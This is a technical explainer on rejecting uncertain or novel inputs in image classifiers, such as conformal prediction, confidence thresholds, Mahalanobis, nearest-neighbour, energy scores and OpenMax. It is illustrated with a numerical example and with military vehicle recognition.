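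A measured curve is also noisy. With 1,000 held-out images from the example, a threshold of 0.9 would produce about 932 labels, of which about five would be wrong. In about 95% of such trials, the number of errors would vary by chance between 2 and 10, giving a measured risk between 0.2% and 1.1%. A builder who picks the best-looking point on the curve will tend to pick one whose measured risk is low partly by chance.

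The builder should fix the threshold and then test it once on fresh images. Even with no errors, the test needs about 500 issued labels to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.6%. The images should come from different vehicles and different passes, because repeated frames add little evidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers an error guarantee even when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. The builder sets aside h labelled images as a calibration set and chooses a score for how strange an image would be as a member of a given class. For each new image, the system tries every class in turn and calculates

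p-value = (number of calibration images at least as strange + 1) / (h + 1).

A conformal predictor keeps every class whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. The resulting set of labels contains the true class with probability at least 1 − ε.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a rejection rule for two classes. The system issues a label only when the set contains exactly one, and otherwise rejects the image as ambiguous (two labels) or novel (none). A set of two always contains the true class and an empty set never does, so all the remaining errors must fall on the single labels:

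error rate among issued labels = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

The formula is exact when the method breaks ties at random and receives the true label after each prediction. A builder can estimate both shares by counting sets, without knowing the true labels.

The error rate among issued labels can be well above ε. If half the images receive a single label and none receive an empty set, an ε of 5% means that 10% of issued labels are wrong. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns of the same problem when only some of the sets are reported.

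In the numerical example, let strangeness be the distance from the class mean and set ε to 1%. With a large calibration set, the system keeps A for readings within 2.58 of 0 and B for readings within 2.58 of 4. It keeps both labels for readings between 1.42 and 2.58, which is almost the band that Chow's rule rejects at c = 0.1. The system rejects 7.2% of known inputs as ambiguous and 0.5% as novel, and about 0.5% of the labels it issues are wrong.

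The choice of ε can make an ambiguous input look novel. At 5%, the system keeps A only for readings up to 1.96 and B only for readings of 2.04 or more. A reading of 2, the most ambiguous one possible, therefore receives an empty set, as a novel input would.

The guarantee holds on average over known inputs and possible calibration sets. To get a guarantee for one particular calibration set, a builder has to run the method at a stricter level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues calculate this level by subtracting √(ln(1/δ) / 2h) from ε, where h is the number of calibration images and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. When ε and δ are both 5%, 10,000 calibration images allow a working level of 3.8%. With 500 images, the subtracted term exceeds 5%, so no usable level remains.

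The method also does not guarantee that many images will get a single label. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that two variants reliably met their coverage targets on aerial images, with sets of typically two or three labels. An analyst might find these sets useful, but a system that accepts only single labels would reject every image with more than one.

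The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. A vehicle from an unseen class breaks this condition because its true label cannot occur in the calibration set. Any non-empty set of labels the system gives that vehicle is wrong, and ε does not limit how often this happens.

Suppose 200 vehicles from the near unseen class, N(5,1), join 1,000 known ones in the example with ε at 1%. The system labels about 187 of the added vehicles B, and 17% of all issued labels are now wrong. The formula, applied to the observed counts, gives an error rate of −0.4%. The negative estimate is at least a warning, because 1.4% of the sets are empty, and over a long run of exchangeable inputs that share cannot exceed ε.

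### Signs of a badly set threshold

Analysts can best check the threshold by sampling the labels issued just above it. If c is 0.1 and the probabilities are correct, about 10% of these labels should be wrong. If 25% are wrong, as they would be with the overconfident network, the threshold is too low. If only 2% are wrong, the system is rejecting images that it should label.

Complaints about rejected images are harder to interpret. Operators will often see the system reject a vehicle they can name at once, but even under the best possible rule, the system would have labelled most rejected images correctly. In the numerical example, the share it would have labelled correctly is about 75% when c is 0.1 and 89% when c is 0.01. If operators find these rejections intolerable, the builder may have set the cost of a rejection too low.

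A sudden change in the rejection rate suggests that the sensor, the weather or the mix of vehicles has changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the system is working properly. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they corrupted test photographs more heavily, rejection became worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, and the classifiers made more mistakes with high confidence. Analysts who review only the rejected images will miss those mistakes, so they also need to check a random sample of the labels the system issues.

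## Why a confidence threshold misses unseen classes

A confidence threshold such as Chow's rule assumes that the list of classes is complete, so a vehicle from an unseen class can easily pass it. The classifier divides a total probability of one among the classes it was trained on, and one class often gets nearly all of it.

### What softmax leaves out

Suppose a network trained on two classes gives one image scores of 12 and 4, and another image scores of 3 and −5. If a score measures how well its class fits, the second image fits both classes far worse. But softmax uses only the difference between the scores, which is 8 for both images, so both get a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−8)), or 0.9997.

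The numerical example has the same problem. Let each class's score be the logarithm of its probability density, omitting a constant both classes share. Then A scores −x²/2 and B scores −(x − 4)²/2.

| Reading x | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | −50 | −18 | 32 | Practically 1 |

At a reading of 10, B's density is about 66 million times lower than at its peak, so the reading fits B badly. But A's density there is about 79 trillion times lower than B's, so B still gets practically all the probability.

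Calibration does not help, because these probabilities are already exact for a vehicle that has to be A or B.

The largest raw score is also an unreliable warning. It falls from 0 at a typical B reading to −18 at a reading of 10, but adding the same number to both scores at any given reading leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network could equally well learn a score of 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B. The largest score would then rise from 8 at a reading of 4 to 32 at a reading of 10, making the unfamiliar reading look more familiar than a typical one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour either version.

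### What a higher threshold does

In the example, confidence grows with distance from 2, the midpoint between A and B. A threshold of 0.9999 therefore accepts only readings below −0.30 or above 4.30. It rejects a reading of 4, the most typical for B, but accepts nearly all of the far unseen class.

| Threshold | Known inputs rejected | Near unseen class accepted | Far unseen class accepted | Wrong labels in a mixed trial |
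|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 99% | 100% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 97% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 39% | 90% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.9999 | 62% | 76% | 100% | 34% |

The last column shows the share of issued labels that are wrong when 200 vehicles from the far unseen class are added to 1,000 known ones. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.9999 nearly doubles that share, because the system withholds hundreds of correct labels but still issues all 200 wrong ones.

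Low confidence is worse than chance as a novelty score here. Its AUROC is 0.24 for the near unseen class and about 0.00001 for the far one, so a far unseen vehicle almost always gets higher confidence than a known one.

The result depends on where the unseen class falls. Suppose a third unseen class follows N(2,1), halfway between A and B. Its readings tend to get low confidence, and a threshold of 0.99 rejects 75% of them while rejecting 20% of known inputs. The AUROC for this class is 0.86. A builder who tested only on such a class would conclude that confidence works well for detecting unseen classes.

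### Confidence far from the training data

Real networks can also become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a large family of image classifiers that replace negative internal values with zero. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

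Multiplying almost any input by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one that it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. There, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the fastest-rising class score and each of the others therefore grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

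The proof requires that no two classes' scores have the same slope in a region, a condition that a normally trained network will hardly ever violate. Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect, because dividing the gap between scores by a fixed T does not stop it growing. In the numerical example, the gap is 4(x − 2), and raising T from 1 to 100 only moves the reading at which B reaches a confidence of 0.9 from 2.55 to about 57.

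In a radial basis function network, by contrast, every score approaches zero as the input gets farther from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities then become nearly equal.

The theorem for ReLU networks does not directly apply to ordinary images because pixel values cannot exceed a fixed maximum, so the researchers also ran experiments on four collections of small images. They multiplied random noise until each network was 99.9% confident about it, which took a median factor between 1.5 and 28. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

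The result was milder on ordinary photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on new images of those classes and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. Confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on noise. Its mean confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more than noise does, mean confidence stayed at 0.76. Training a network this way may therefore do little to lower its confidence on an unlisted vehicle that resembles a listed one.

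### When the best rule rejects a confident input

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best possible rule for both kinds of rejection when one class is missing from a classifier's training data. In the special case where only novelty errors matter, the rule rejects an image if u, the true probability given the image that the vehicle belongs to the missing class, exceeds a threshold t. This threshold depends on how serious each of the two errors is and on how common the missing class is.

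The classifier has no estimate of u. It takes the probability that remains for the known classes and rescales it to sum to one, so

confidence = (true probability of the likeliest known class) / (1 − u).

Rejecting when u is above t is therefore the same as rejecting when

confidence > (true probability of the likeliest known class) / (1 − t).

This is Lemma 3.2 in their paper. The inequality points the opposite way from an ordinary confidence threshold, and its right-hand side changes from image to image.

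Suppose t is 0.5, and an image has a 4% probability of showing a tank, 1% of showing a truck and 95% of showing the missing class. The classifier's confidence in "tank" is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. This exceeds the limit of 0.04 / 0.5, or 0.08, so the best rule rejects the image. Another image might have an 80% probability of showing a tank, 20% of showing a truck and 0% of showing the missing class. The confidence is again 0.8, but the limit is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the best rule accepts this image.

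In the numerical example, readings of 8 and −4 get the same confidence because they are equally far from the midpoint. If the far unseen class is as common as A and B, a reading of 8 has a 99.8% probability of coming from it, while a reading of −4 almost certainly comes from an unusual member of A. A confidence threshold cannot separate the two, whether it rejects labels above or below it, so the lemma is not a reason to reject confident labels.

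Example 3.3 in the same work shows that confidence can be unrelated to the probability of the missing class. Suppose there are nine known classes, all equally likely for every image. The confidence is then always 1/9, whether the missing class has a probability of 1% or 99%. A threshold above 1/9 rejects every image, and any other threshold accepts every image.

Lemma 3.4 generalises the example by showing that every fixed threshold disagrees with the best rule in some case. If the threshold accepts every image in the example, the best rule rejects them all when the missing class is almost certain, and if the threshold rejects every image, the best rule accepts them all when the missing class is almost impossible. The published proof swaps "accept" and "reject", and an inequality in the example is also reversed, but the disagreement still follows.

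The lemma proves only that bad cases exist, and its proof uses known classes that nobody could tell apart. Experiments are needed to measure how often a confidence threshold fails on real images.

### False acceptance in trained networks

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a modest network on CIFAR-100 and tested it against five outside image collections. Using low confidence to distinguish outside images from known ones gave an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.63, close to chance. A confidence threshold that caught 95% of the outside images would also have rejected between 81% and 93% of the known ones.

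Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 rejection methods on 44 datasets and included performance on out-of-distribution inputs among their criteria. No method was clearly best, and most did not differ significantly. One of the 18 was the plain confidence threshold, which they set so that the classifier would accept a chosen share of held-out data. Those data all come from known classes, so this procedure does not limit how often the classifier accepts inputs from unknown classes.

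In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (May 2026), Chen, Xiao and Fang studied unseen classes that are close to known ones. They trained a simple classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others, using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they left unchanged. With a confidence threshold, the system accepted 16.3% of all images of unseen species and 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9.

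Both rates are based on the same accepted images. A threshold of 0.9 or lower would have accepted every unseen image with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the second rate would be 100%. The threshold must therefore be above 0.9, so all the accepted images belong to the high-confidence group. Dividing 16.3% by 44.2% shows that about 37% of the unseen birds had a confidence of at least 0.9. That figure is more worrying for a builder, because a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of them.

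The threshold that Chen and colleagues used already rejected 24% of the known birds. A stricter one reduced false acceptance to 9.7% but rejected 41% of the known birds. Raising the threshold does help on these birds, unlike in the numerical example, but each reduction in false acceptance loses many correct labels.

Their results on aircraft, with 50 known variants and 50 unseen ones, are closer to the military problem. The confidence threshold rejected 47.5% of the known aircraft and still accepted 31.1% of the unseen ones. It accepted 87% of the unseen aircraft whose confidence was at least 0.9. With ResNet50, an older network, in place of DINOv2, it accepted 48% of the unseen aircraft at that confidence level.

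Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger features can increase the risk. Their comparison offers some support, but the older network labelled only 10% of the known aircraft correctly after rejection, compared with 50% for DINOv2. The two networks also put different images in the high-confidence group, so the rise from 48% to 87% is not enough alone to determine how much total false acceptance changed.

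In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of overconfidence to overlap between the features of known and unseen classes. They added random noise to a trained network's weights and measured how much its predictions changed. Predictions were more consistent for inputs far from the known data than for known inputs, as would happen if the gaps between the distant inputs' class scores were already very large. The measure separated known and unseen classes poorly where they overlapped.

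### Checking the predicted class

Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, which checks whether an image belongs to the classifier's predicted class. It measures how close the image's features are to those of the nearest training images in that class, relative to a limit set for the class. It also checks whether other classes are nearly as close, whether most of the nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class, and whether that class has the nearest centre by a clear margin.

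Each check produces a strength between 0 and 1, and EGUR-A keeps only the weakest, so a good result on one check cannot make up for failing another. It then adds a measure of how far the features lie outside the subspace that best describes the known training data. A weight chosen using known images balances the two parts.

The comparison is fairest when both methods reject the same share of known inputs. The third dataset, ImageNet-hard, has 500 known classes of everyday objects and 980 unseen classes that resemble them.

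| Dataset | Known inputs rejected | Unseen inputs accepted: confidence, EGUR-A | Accepted among unseen inputs with confidence of at least 0.9: confidence, EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 9.7%, 11.6% | 26%, 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 11.6%, 8.8% | 33%, 7% |
| ImageNet-hard | 24% | 24.1%, 12.7% | 85%, 34% |

EGUR-A accepts fewer of the high-confidence unseen inputs on all three datasets, but on birds it accepts more unseen inputs overall than the plain confidence threshold does. The gain on aircraft is large, but the system also rejects 70% of aircraft from known classes, which few users would want. On ImageNet-hard, the subspace measure accounts for most of the improvement, and a simpler combination that gave it all the weight did slightly better, at 32%.

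The method sets its weight with a rule that uses no unseen images, but results on unseen classes influenced the rule's design. The rule still picked the best of the weights tried on a fourth dataset, of cars, which the team had not used to design it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot separate an unseen class from a known one when their features fully overlap.

### Why better classifiers often reject better

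Simple scores have done much better in other experiments. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes of standard image collections and held out the rest. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unseen ones.

Part of that correlation arises because some collections, such as handwritten digits, are easy in both respects. Stronger evidence comes from improving one classifier on one collection. On TinyImageNet, changes that included longer training and more varied training images raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and the AUROC of the largest raw score from 0.70 to 0.83. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the correlation across network designs was 0.88 for unseen classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within one family of networks, it was almost perfect for both kinds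 of unseen class.

A new rejection method may look good mainly because its developers compared it with a poorly trained classifier. Earlier papers reported an AUROC of 0.58 for plain confidence on TinyImageNet, using networks trained for 30 passes through the data. With better training, plain confidence reached 0.83, above the best published results of the more complex methods that Vaze and colleagues compared.

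One of two explanations Vaze and colleagues offer is that a more accurate network should be better calibrated, so its low confidence is a more reliable sign that it may be wrong. Calibration concerns only known classes, so this helps with unseen ones only if the network responds to them as it does to difficult images of known classes.

Their other explanation concerns the features from which the network computes its scores. Cross-entropy training moves the features of easily recognised images away from the origin, since larger features produce wider gaps between the scores. Wide gaps increase the loss when the predicted label is wrong, so the features of difficult images stay closer to the origin. The researchers found that, on average, the features of images from unseen classes also stayed closer. Near the origin, the scores are all small and close together, which lowers both the confidence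 and the largest raw score. Softmax discards some information about the scores' size, and using the largest raw score instead of the softmax confidence improved AUROC by 0.003 to 0.035 across six benchmarks.

An image with small features is like a reading near 2 in the numerical example, because no known class stands out. If a better sensor halved the standard deviation of every class, known and unseen, accuracy on A and B would rise from 97.7% to 99.997%, but the effect on rejection would depend on the unseen class.

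| Unseen class | AUROC of low confidence, original sensor | AUROC, better sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, centred at 2 | 0.86 | 0.995 |
| Near, centred at 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Far, centred at 10 | About 0 | About 0 |

The better classifier rejects the middle class more reliably and the near class less reliably, so Vaze and colleagues' correlation is compatible with the failures that Chen and colleagues report. Unseen objects often lack the features that mark any known class, and a good classifier gives them low confidence. A new variant or a good decoy has most of the features of one known class, so a better classifier is more likely to accept it.

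### Where the pattern stops

A builder cannot predict from accuracy on known classes which unseen classes will turn up. Vaze and colleagues sorted unseen birds and aircraft by how many visible attributes they shared with the known ones. For the same bird classifier, AUROC fell from 0.88 on species that shared fewer attributes to 0.79 on those that shared more. For aircraft, it fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

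They also noticed that the trend became less clear at very high accuracy. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) gives an example from an electronic nose that detects plant disease. Every classifier scored between 0.986 and 0.996 on the known classes, yet the methods differed once unseen classes appeared. Likewise, when a vehicle recogniser is nearly perfect on the classes it knows, a further gain in accuracy is little guide to how well it rejects unknown ones.

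When a classifier is weak, simple scores do a poor job of separating known classes from unseen ones. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), accuracy on known seizure types ranged from 55% to 74%, and confidence detected unseen types with an AUROC of 0.55. The energy score, which combines the classifier's raw scores without normalising them, reached 0.64.

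*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) supports the correlation between accuracy and rejection in a new setting, recognising actions in video from a handful of examples. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, but each was calculated from only five datasets, and differences in the datasets' difficulty could account for much of the correlation.

Rejection can also improve while accuracy falls. *BackMix* (2025) examined classifiers that had learned to identify objects partly from their backgrounds. Replacing the backgrounds of the training images with other images improved rejection of unseen classes but slightly lowered accuracy on known ones. A vehicle classifier could also learn to rely on the background if each vehicle type in its training data stood on a different kind of ground. It might then confidently label an unseen vehicle on familiar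 ground as a known type.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that larger models and more data do not remove the underlying problem, because being uncertain about the label is not the same as being outside the training distribution. Training suited to the task can still improve detection substantially. Chen and colleagues and Vaze and colleagues both used the largest raw score to separate 50 known aircraft variants from 50 unseen ones. The AUROC was 0.57 with unchanged DINOv2 features and 0.82 to 0.91 with a network that Vaze and colleagues had trained further on the known aircraft. Even that network ranked about 18% of known-unseen pairs wrongly when the unseen aircraft resembled the known ones.

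## Scoring novelty from the known classes alone

A builder who has no examples of unseen vehicles can still measure how badly an image fits the classes the system knows, and all the scores below do this. The builder calculates the score for known images held out of training, then sets a threshold that accepts a chosen share of them, often 95%. As with a confidence threshold set this way, this limits how many known vehicles the system rejects but not how many unseen ones it accepts.

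### A distance rule in the numerical example

The simplest novelty score is the distance from a reading to the nearer class mean. If the system flags any reading more than three standard deviations from both means, it accepts everything from −3 to 7. This rule flags 0.13% of known inputs and 99.9% of the far unseen class, but only 2.3% of the near one.

A tighter cut-off helps less than a builder might hope. The table includes the middle class from the previous section, centred at 2.

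| Cut-off, in standard deviations | Known inputs flagged | Near class flagged | Middle class flagged | Far class flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | Almost none | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | Almost none | Practically all |
| 1.84 | 5% | 20% | 13% | Practically all |

The system flags readings between A and B only when the cut-off drops below 2, because the accepted ranges of the two classes overlap until then.

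Scoring novelty by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.64 for the near class, 0.73 for the middle class and almost 1 for the far class. Scoring it by low confidence gives 0.24, 0.86 and almost 0. Distance therefore works well on the far class, where confidence does worst, but it is the weaker score for objects that fall between two known classes, which is one reason to use both.

### Distance to class means

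Real systems measure distance between features, the numbers a network extracts from an image just before it computes the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much each feature normally varies and for which features vary together:

d(c) = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here φ is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the variation within classes. The novelty score is the smallest d(c) over all the known classes. With a single feature, d(c) is the square of the number of standard deviations between the reading and the class average, so the three-standard-deviation rule flags any reading whose score exceeds 9.

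Suppose the two features are a vehicle's length and width, with a correlation of 0.9 within a class. A vehicle two standard deviations longer and two wider than average scores 4.2. One that is two standard deviations longer but two narrower scores 80, because long, narrow vehicles hardly ever occur in that class, even though both vehicles are equally far from the average in straight-line distance.

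A cut-off of 9 is too low for a network with many features, because the squared distance adds up variation from all of them. For a single class with normally distributed features, this cut-off wrongly flags 0.3% of images with one feature, 1.1% with two and 53% with ten. The builder therefore has to set the cut-off from held-out images. The covariance matrix also has no inverse unless there are more training images than features, and a large network may have 1,024 features.

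The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many networks violate both assumptions. It tested image classifiers on NINCO, which contains photographs of objects outside the classifiers' 1,000 known classes, with thresholds that accepted 95% of known images. One network with 87.1% accuracy on the known classes accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images, while another with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%.

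They traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared features. In the weaker network, this length varied far more within and between classes than it would under a normal distribution. Images with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether or not their class was known.

A shared covariance matrix can cause this kind of error. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 and another, equally common, has 3. The shared variance is 5, the average of 1 and 9, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.2. An object four standard deviations from the mean of the tighter class then appears to be only 1.8 standard deviations away, so the system accepts it.

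Müller and Hein fix this by dividing each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. This improved detection consistently across 44 networks, and the best network accepted 18.4% of the NINCO images. The effect of vector length also explains why the original method often accepted plain black or single-colour images. These images produce little activity in the network and therefore have short feature vectors.

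Vaze and colleagues found that images from unseen classes tend to have short feature vectors. This lowers their largest raw score, which makes them easier to detect with that score, but it can make the Mahalanobis distance less effective. One score may therefore work well on a network where the other does not.

Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to one normal distribution fitted to all the training data regardless of class. Its inventors intended it for unseen classes that are close to the known ones. In the numerical example the overall distribution has mean 2 and variance 5, so a reading of 5 scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A reading of 4, the most typical for B, also scores −0.8, so the variant does not help distinguish the two. It also gives readings of 2 and 7 the same score, so it partly measures ambiguity.

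### Modelling one target at a time

Bapst and colleagues built a separate model of each aircraft from images of that aircraft alone. For each feature, they measured how far training images fell from the average and fitted a distribution to those distances. For each feature of a new image, F is the share of the fitted distribution closer to the average than the new value. The novelty score is the sum of −log(1 − F) over all features. A feature more unusual than 99% of training values adds 4.6, and one more unusual than 99.9% adds 6.9.

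If the features were independent, the sum for a genuine target would follow a gamma distribution with a mean equal to the number of features. Image features are correlated, so Bapst and colleagues widened the distribution to account for this. With 576 features and an average correlation of 0.1 between pairs, the formula treats them as about ten independent features, and the standard deviation of the sum rises from 24 to about 184. Ignoring the correlation would lead a system to reject many genuine targets.

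The approach suits targets with few photographs. The researchers made 2,000 training images from one computer model of each aircraft by shifting, rotating, scaling, blurring and partly hiding it. Recognisers trained on these images could separate real target aircraft from other objects. However, scores for real and synthetic images of the same aircraft were distributed differently, so the researchers still needed some real images to set the threshold.

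### Distance to the nearest training images

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, extract the features of every training image, divide each feature vector by its length and store the results. They process a new image in the same way and use the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector as the novelty score. They set k to 50 for a dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred.

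In the numerical example, suppose the system stores 1,000 readings, half from each class, and k is 10. The tenth-nearest stored reading is typically about 0.025 away from a reading of 4, 0.09 from a reading of 2 and 3.9 from a reading of 10. The distance is larger where training data are sparser, so the score estimates how common similar inputs were in training.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by calculating the same distance for every image in a reference set and sorting the results. To reject 5% of known images, the builder picks the value that 95% of these distances fall below. If the reference set is also the training set, each image must not count as its own neighbour. Held-out images are safer, because a network often groups its training images more tightly than new ones.

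Sun and colleagues compared several scores using one network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of outside images that each score accepted when it accepted 95% of known images.

| Outside images | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 59.7% | 54.4% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45.2% | 10.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 54.6% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
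| Textures | 66.5% | 55.2% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 62.5% | 42.8% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The nearest-neighbour score has the best average, although it isn't the best on any single collection. The Mahalanobis distance, used here without Müller and Hein's correction, ranges from excellent to worse than confidence. A builder who doesn't know what the system will encounter may reasonably prefer the nearest-neighbour score because it never fails badly, although 48% is not a good result.

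Changing how the network was trained helped more than changing the score. Sun and colleagues retrained it with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. This loss needs labels only for the known classes. Average false acceptance fell to 11.1% with nearest neighbours and 16.5% with a Mahalanobis score. The rates were 38.8% and 45.5%, respectively, when the outside images came from the similar CIFAR-100 collection.

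Rare classes are a particular problem for this method. If the training set has 20 images of a launcher and k is 50, at least 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours must be other vehicles, so an ordinary launcher may look novel. A small k avoids this but makes the score sensitive to single mistakes. With k = 1, one mislabelled image of a tractor is enough to make similar tractors look familiar.

### The raw scores before softmax

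The cheapest novelty scores use numbers that the classifier has already computed. The maximum logit is the largest raw class score, and a low value suggests novelty. The energy score uses every class score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it for K classes as

E = −T × log(exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + … + exp(s_K/T)),

where T is a temperature, normally 1. A high energy suggests novelty.

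In the previous section, an image with scores of 12 and 4 had the same confidence as one with scores of 3 and −5. Their energies are about −12 and −3, so a threshold of −8 would accept the first and reject the second. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest score, and adding the largest score cancels the overall level of the scores, which is still present in the energy.

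Energy and the maximum logit usually give similar results. At a temperature of 1, the negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of known classes. For ten classes, that is 2.3. The difference approaches zero as the temperature does.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 95% of known images accepted, scoring by energy instead of confidence reduced the average false acceptance rate over six outside collections from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On textures and house numbers, energy had a slightly worse AUROC than confidence, even though it falsely accepted fewer images at the 95% setting. A builder who has already decided how many known vehicles the system may reject should compare the scores' false acceptance rates at that rejection rate.

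Liu and colleagues argue that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. They treat exp(s) for each class as proportional to the joint density of the image and the class, so the sum over the classes is proportional to the density of the image. When the scores in the numerical example are the logarithms of the class densities, this relationship is exact, and the negative energy is 0 at a reading of 4, −1.3 at 2 and −18 at 10.

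But a classifier doesn't have to learn those scores. With the equally accurate alternative from the previous section, 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B, the negative energies are 8, 0.7 and 32, so the far unseen class scores as more familiar than anything in the training data. The loss permits this because, as Liu and colleagues' gradient formula shows, each training step pushes the correct class's score up and the other scores down by the same total amount, which puts no direct pressure on their average.

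Energy can also favour particular classes. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained classifier may give some classes higher scores on average, regardless of the image. Suppose the truck score averages 5 over known images and the howitzer score averages 2. An unseen vehicle with a truck score of 7 would then look more familiar than a howitzer with a howitzer score of 6. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average before calculating the energy, which leaves 2 for the unseen vehicle and 4 for the howitzer. This removes constant differences between classes, but does not correct a level that rises from one image to the next, as in the example with 4x − 8.

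### OpenMax

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a trained classifier without any further training of the network. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, introduced it as a replacement for softmax. Preparation takes three steps:

1. For each known class, collect the raw score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, and average them.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average.
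3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

For a new image, the system measures the distance from its score vector to the average of each of the α highest-scoring classes. The fitted curve converts each distance into a number F between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the distance is extreme even for that class. The class in rank i keeps a share w of its score, where

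w = 1 − F × (α − i)/α.

The unknown class's score is the sum of the amounts removed from the known classes' scores. Softmax then converts all the scores into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the largest probability is below a threshold. The second condition is an ordinary confidence test, which Bendale and Boult kept because some unseen objects produce weak scores without being far from a class average.

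The published algorithm prints exp(−…), which is 1 − F for a Weibull distribution, but the correct term is F, as the accompanying text describes. Implementing the printed formula would reduce the scores of typical class members and leave those of outliers unchanged.

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 6 for a tank, 2 for a carrier and 1 for a truck, and α is 3. F is 0.99 for the carrier, since the image looks nothing like one. The truck's score doesn't change, because the factor for the third-ranked class is zero.

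| | Tank | Carrier | Truck | Unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6 | 2 | 1 | None | Tank, 98% |
| Typical tank (F = 0.05) | 5.80 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.86 | Tank, 97% |
| Far from every known tank (F = 0.95) | 2.20 | 1.34 | 1 | 4.46 | Unknown, 85% |

The calculation depends on where the scores are centred. Subtracting 10 from every score on every image would not change the softmax probabilities or the distances from the class averages. But the third image would start with scores of −4, −8 and −9, and multiplying a negative score by a share below 1 raises it. OpenMax would then label the image a tank with a probability of 96%. Before using the method, a builder should check that the highest scores are reliably positive.

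Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images that an algorithm built to produce confident but meaningless labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best confidence threshold did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did especially well on the fooling images, so the gain may be smaller for real unseen objects. Bendale and Boult also warn that the system will probably not reject an unseen class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one.

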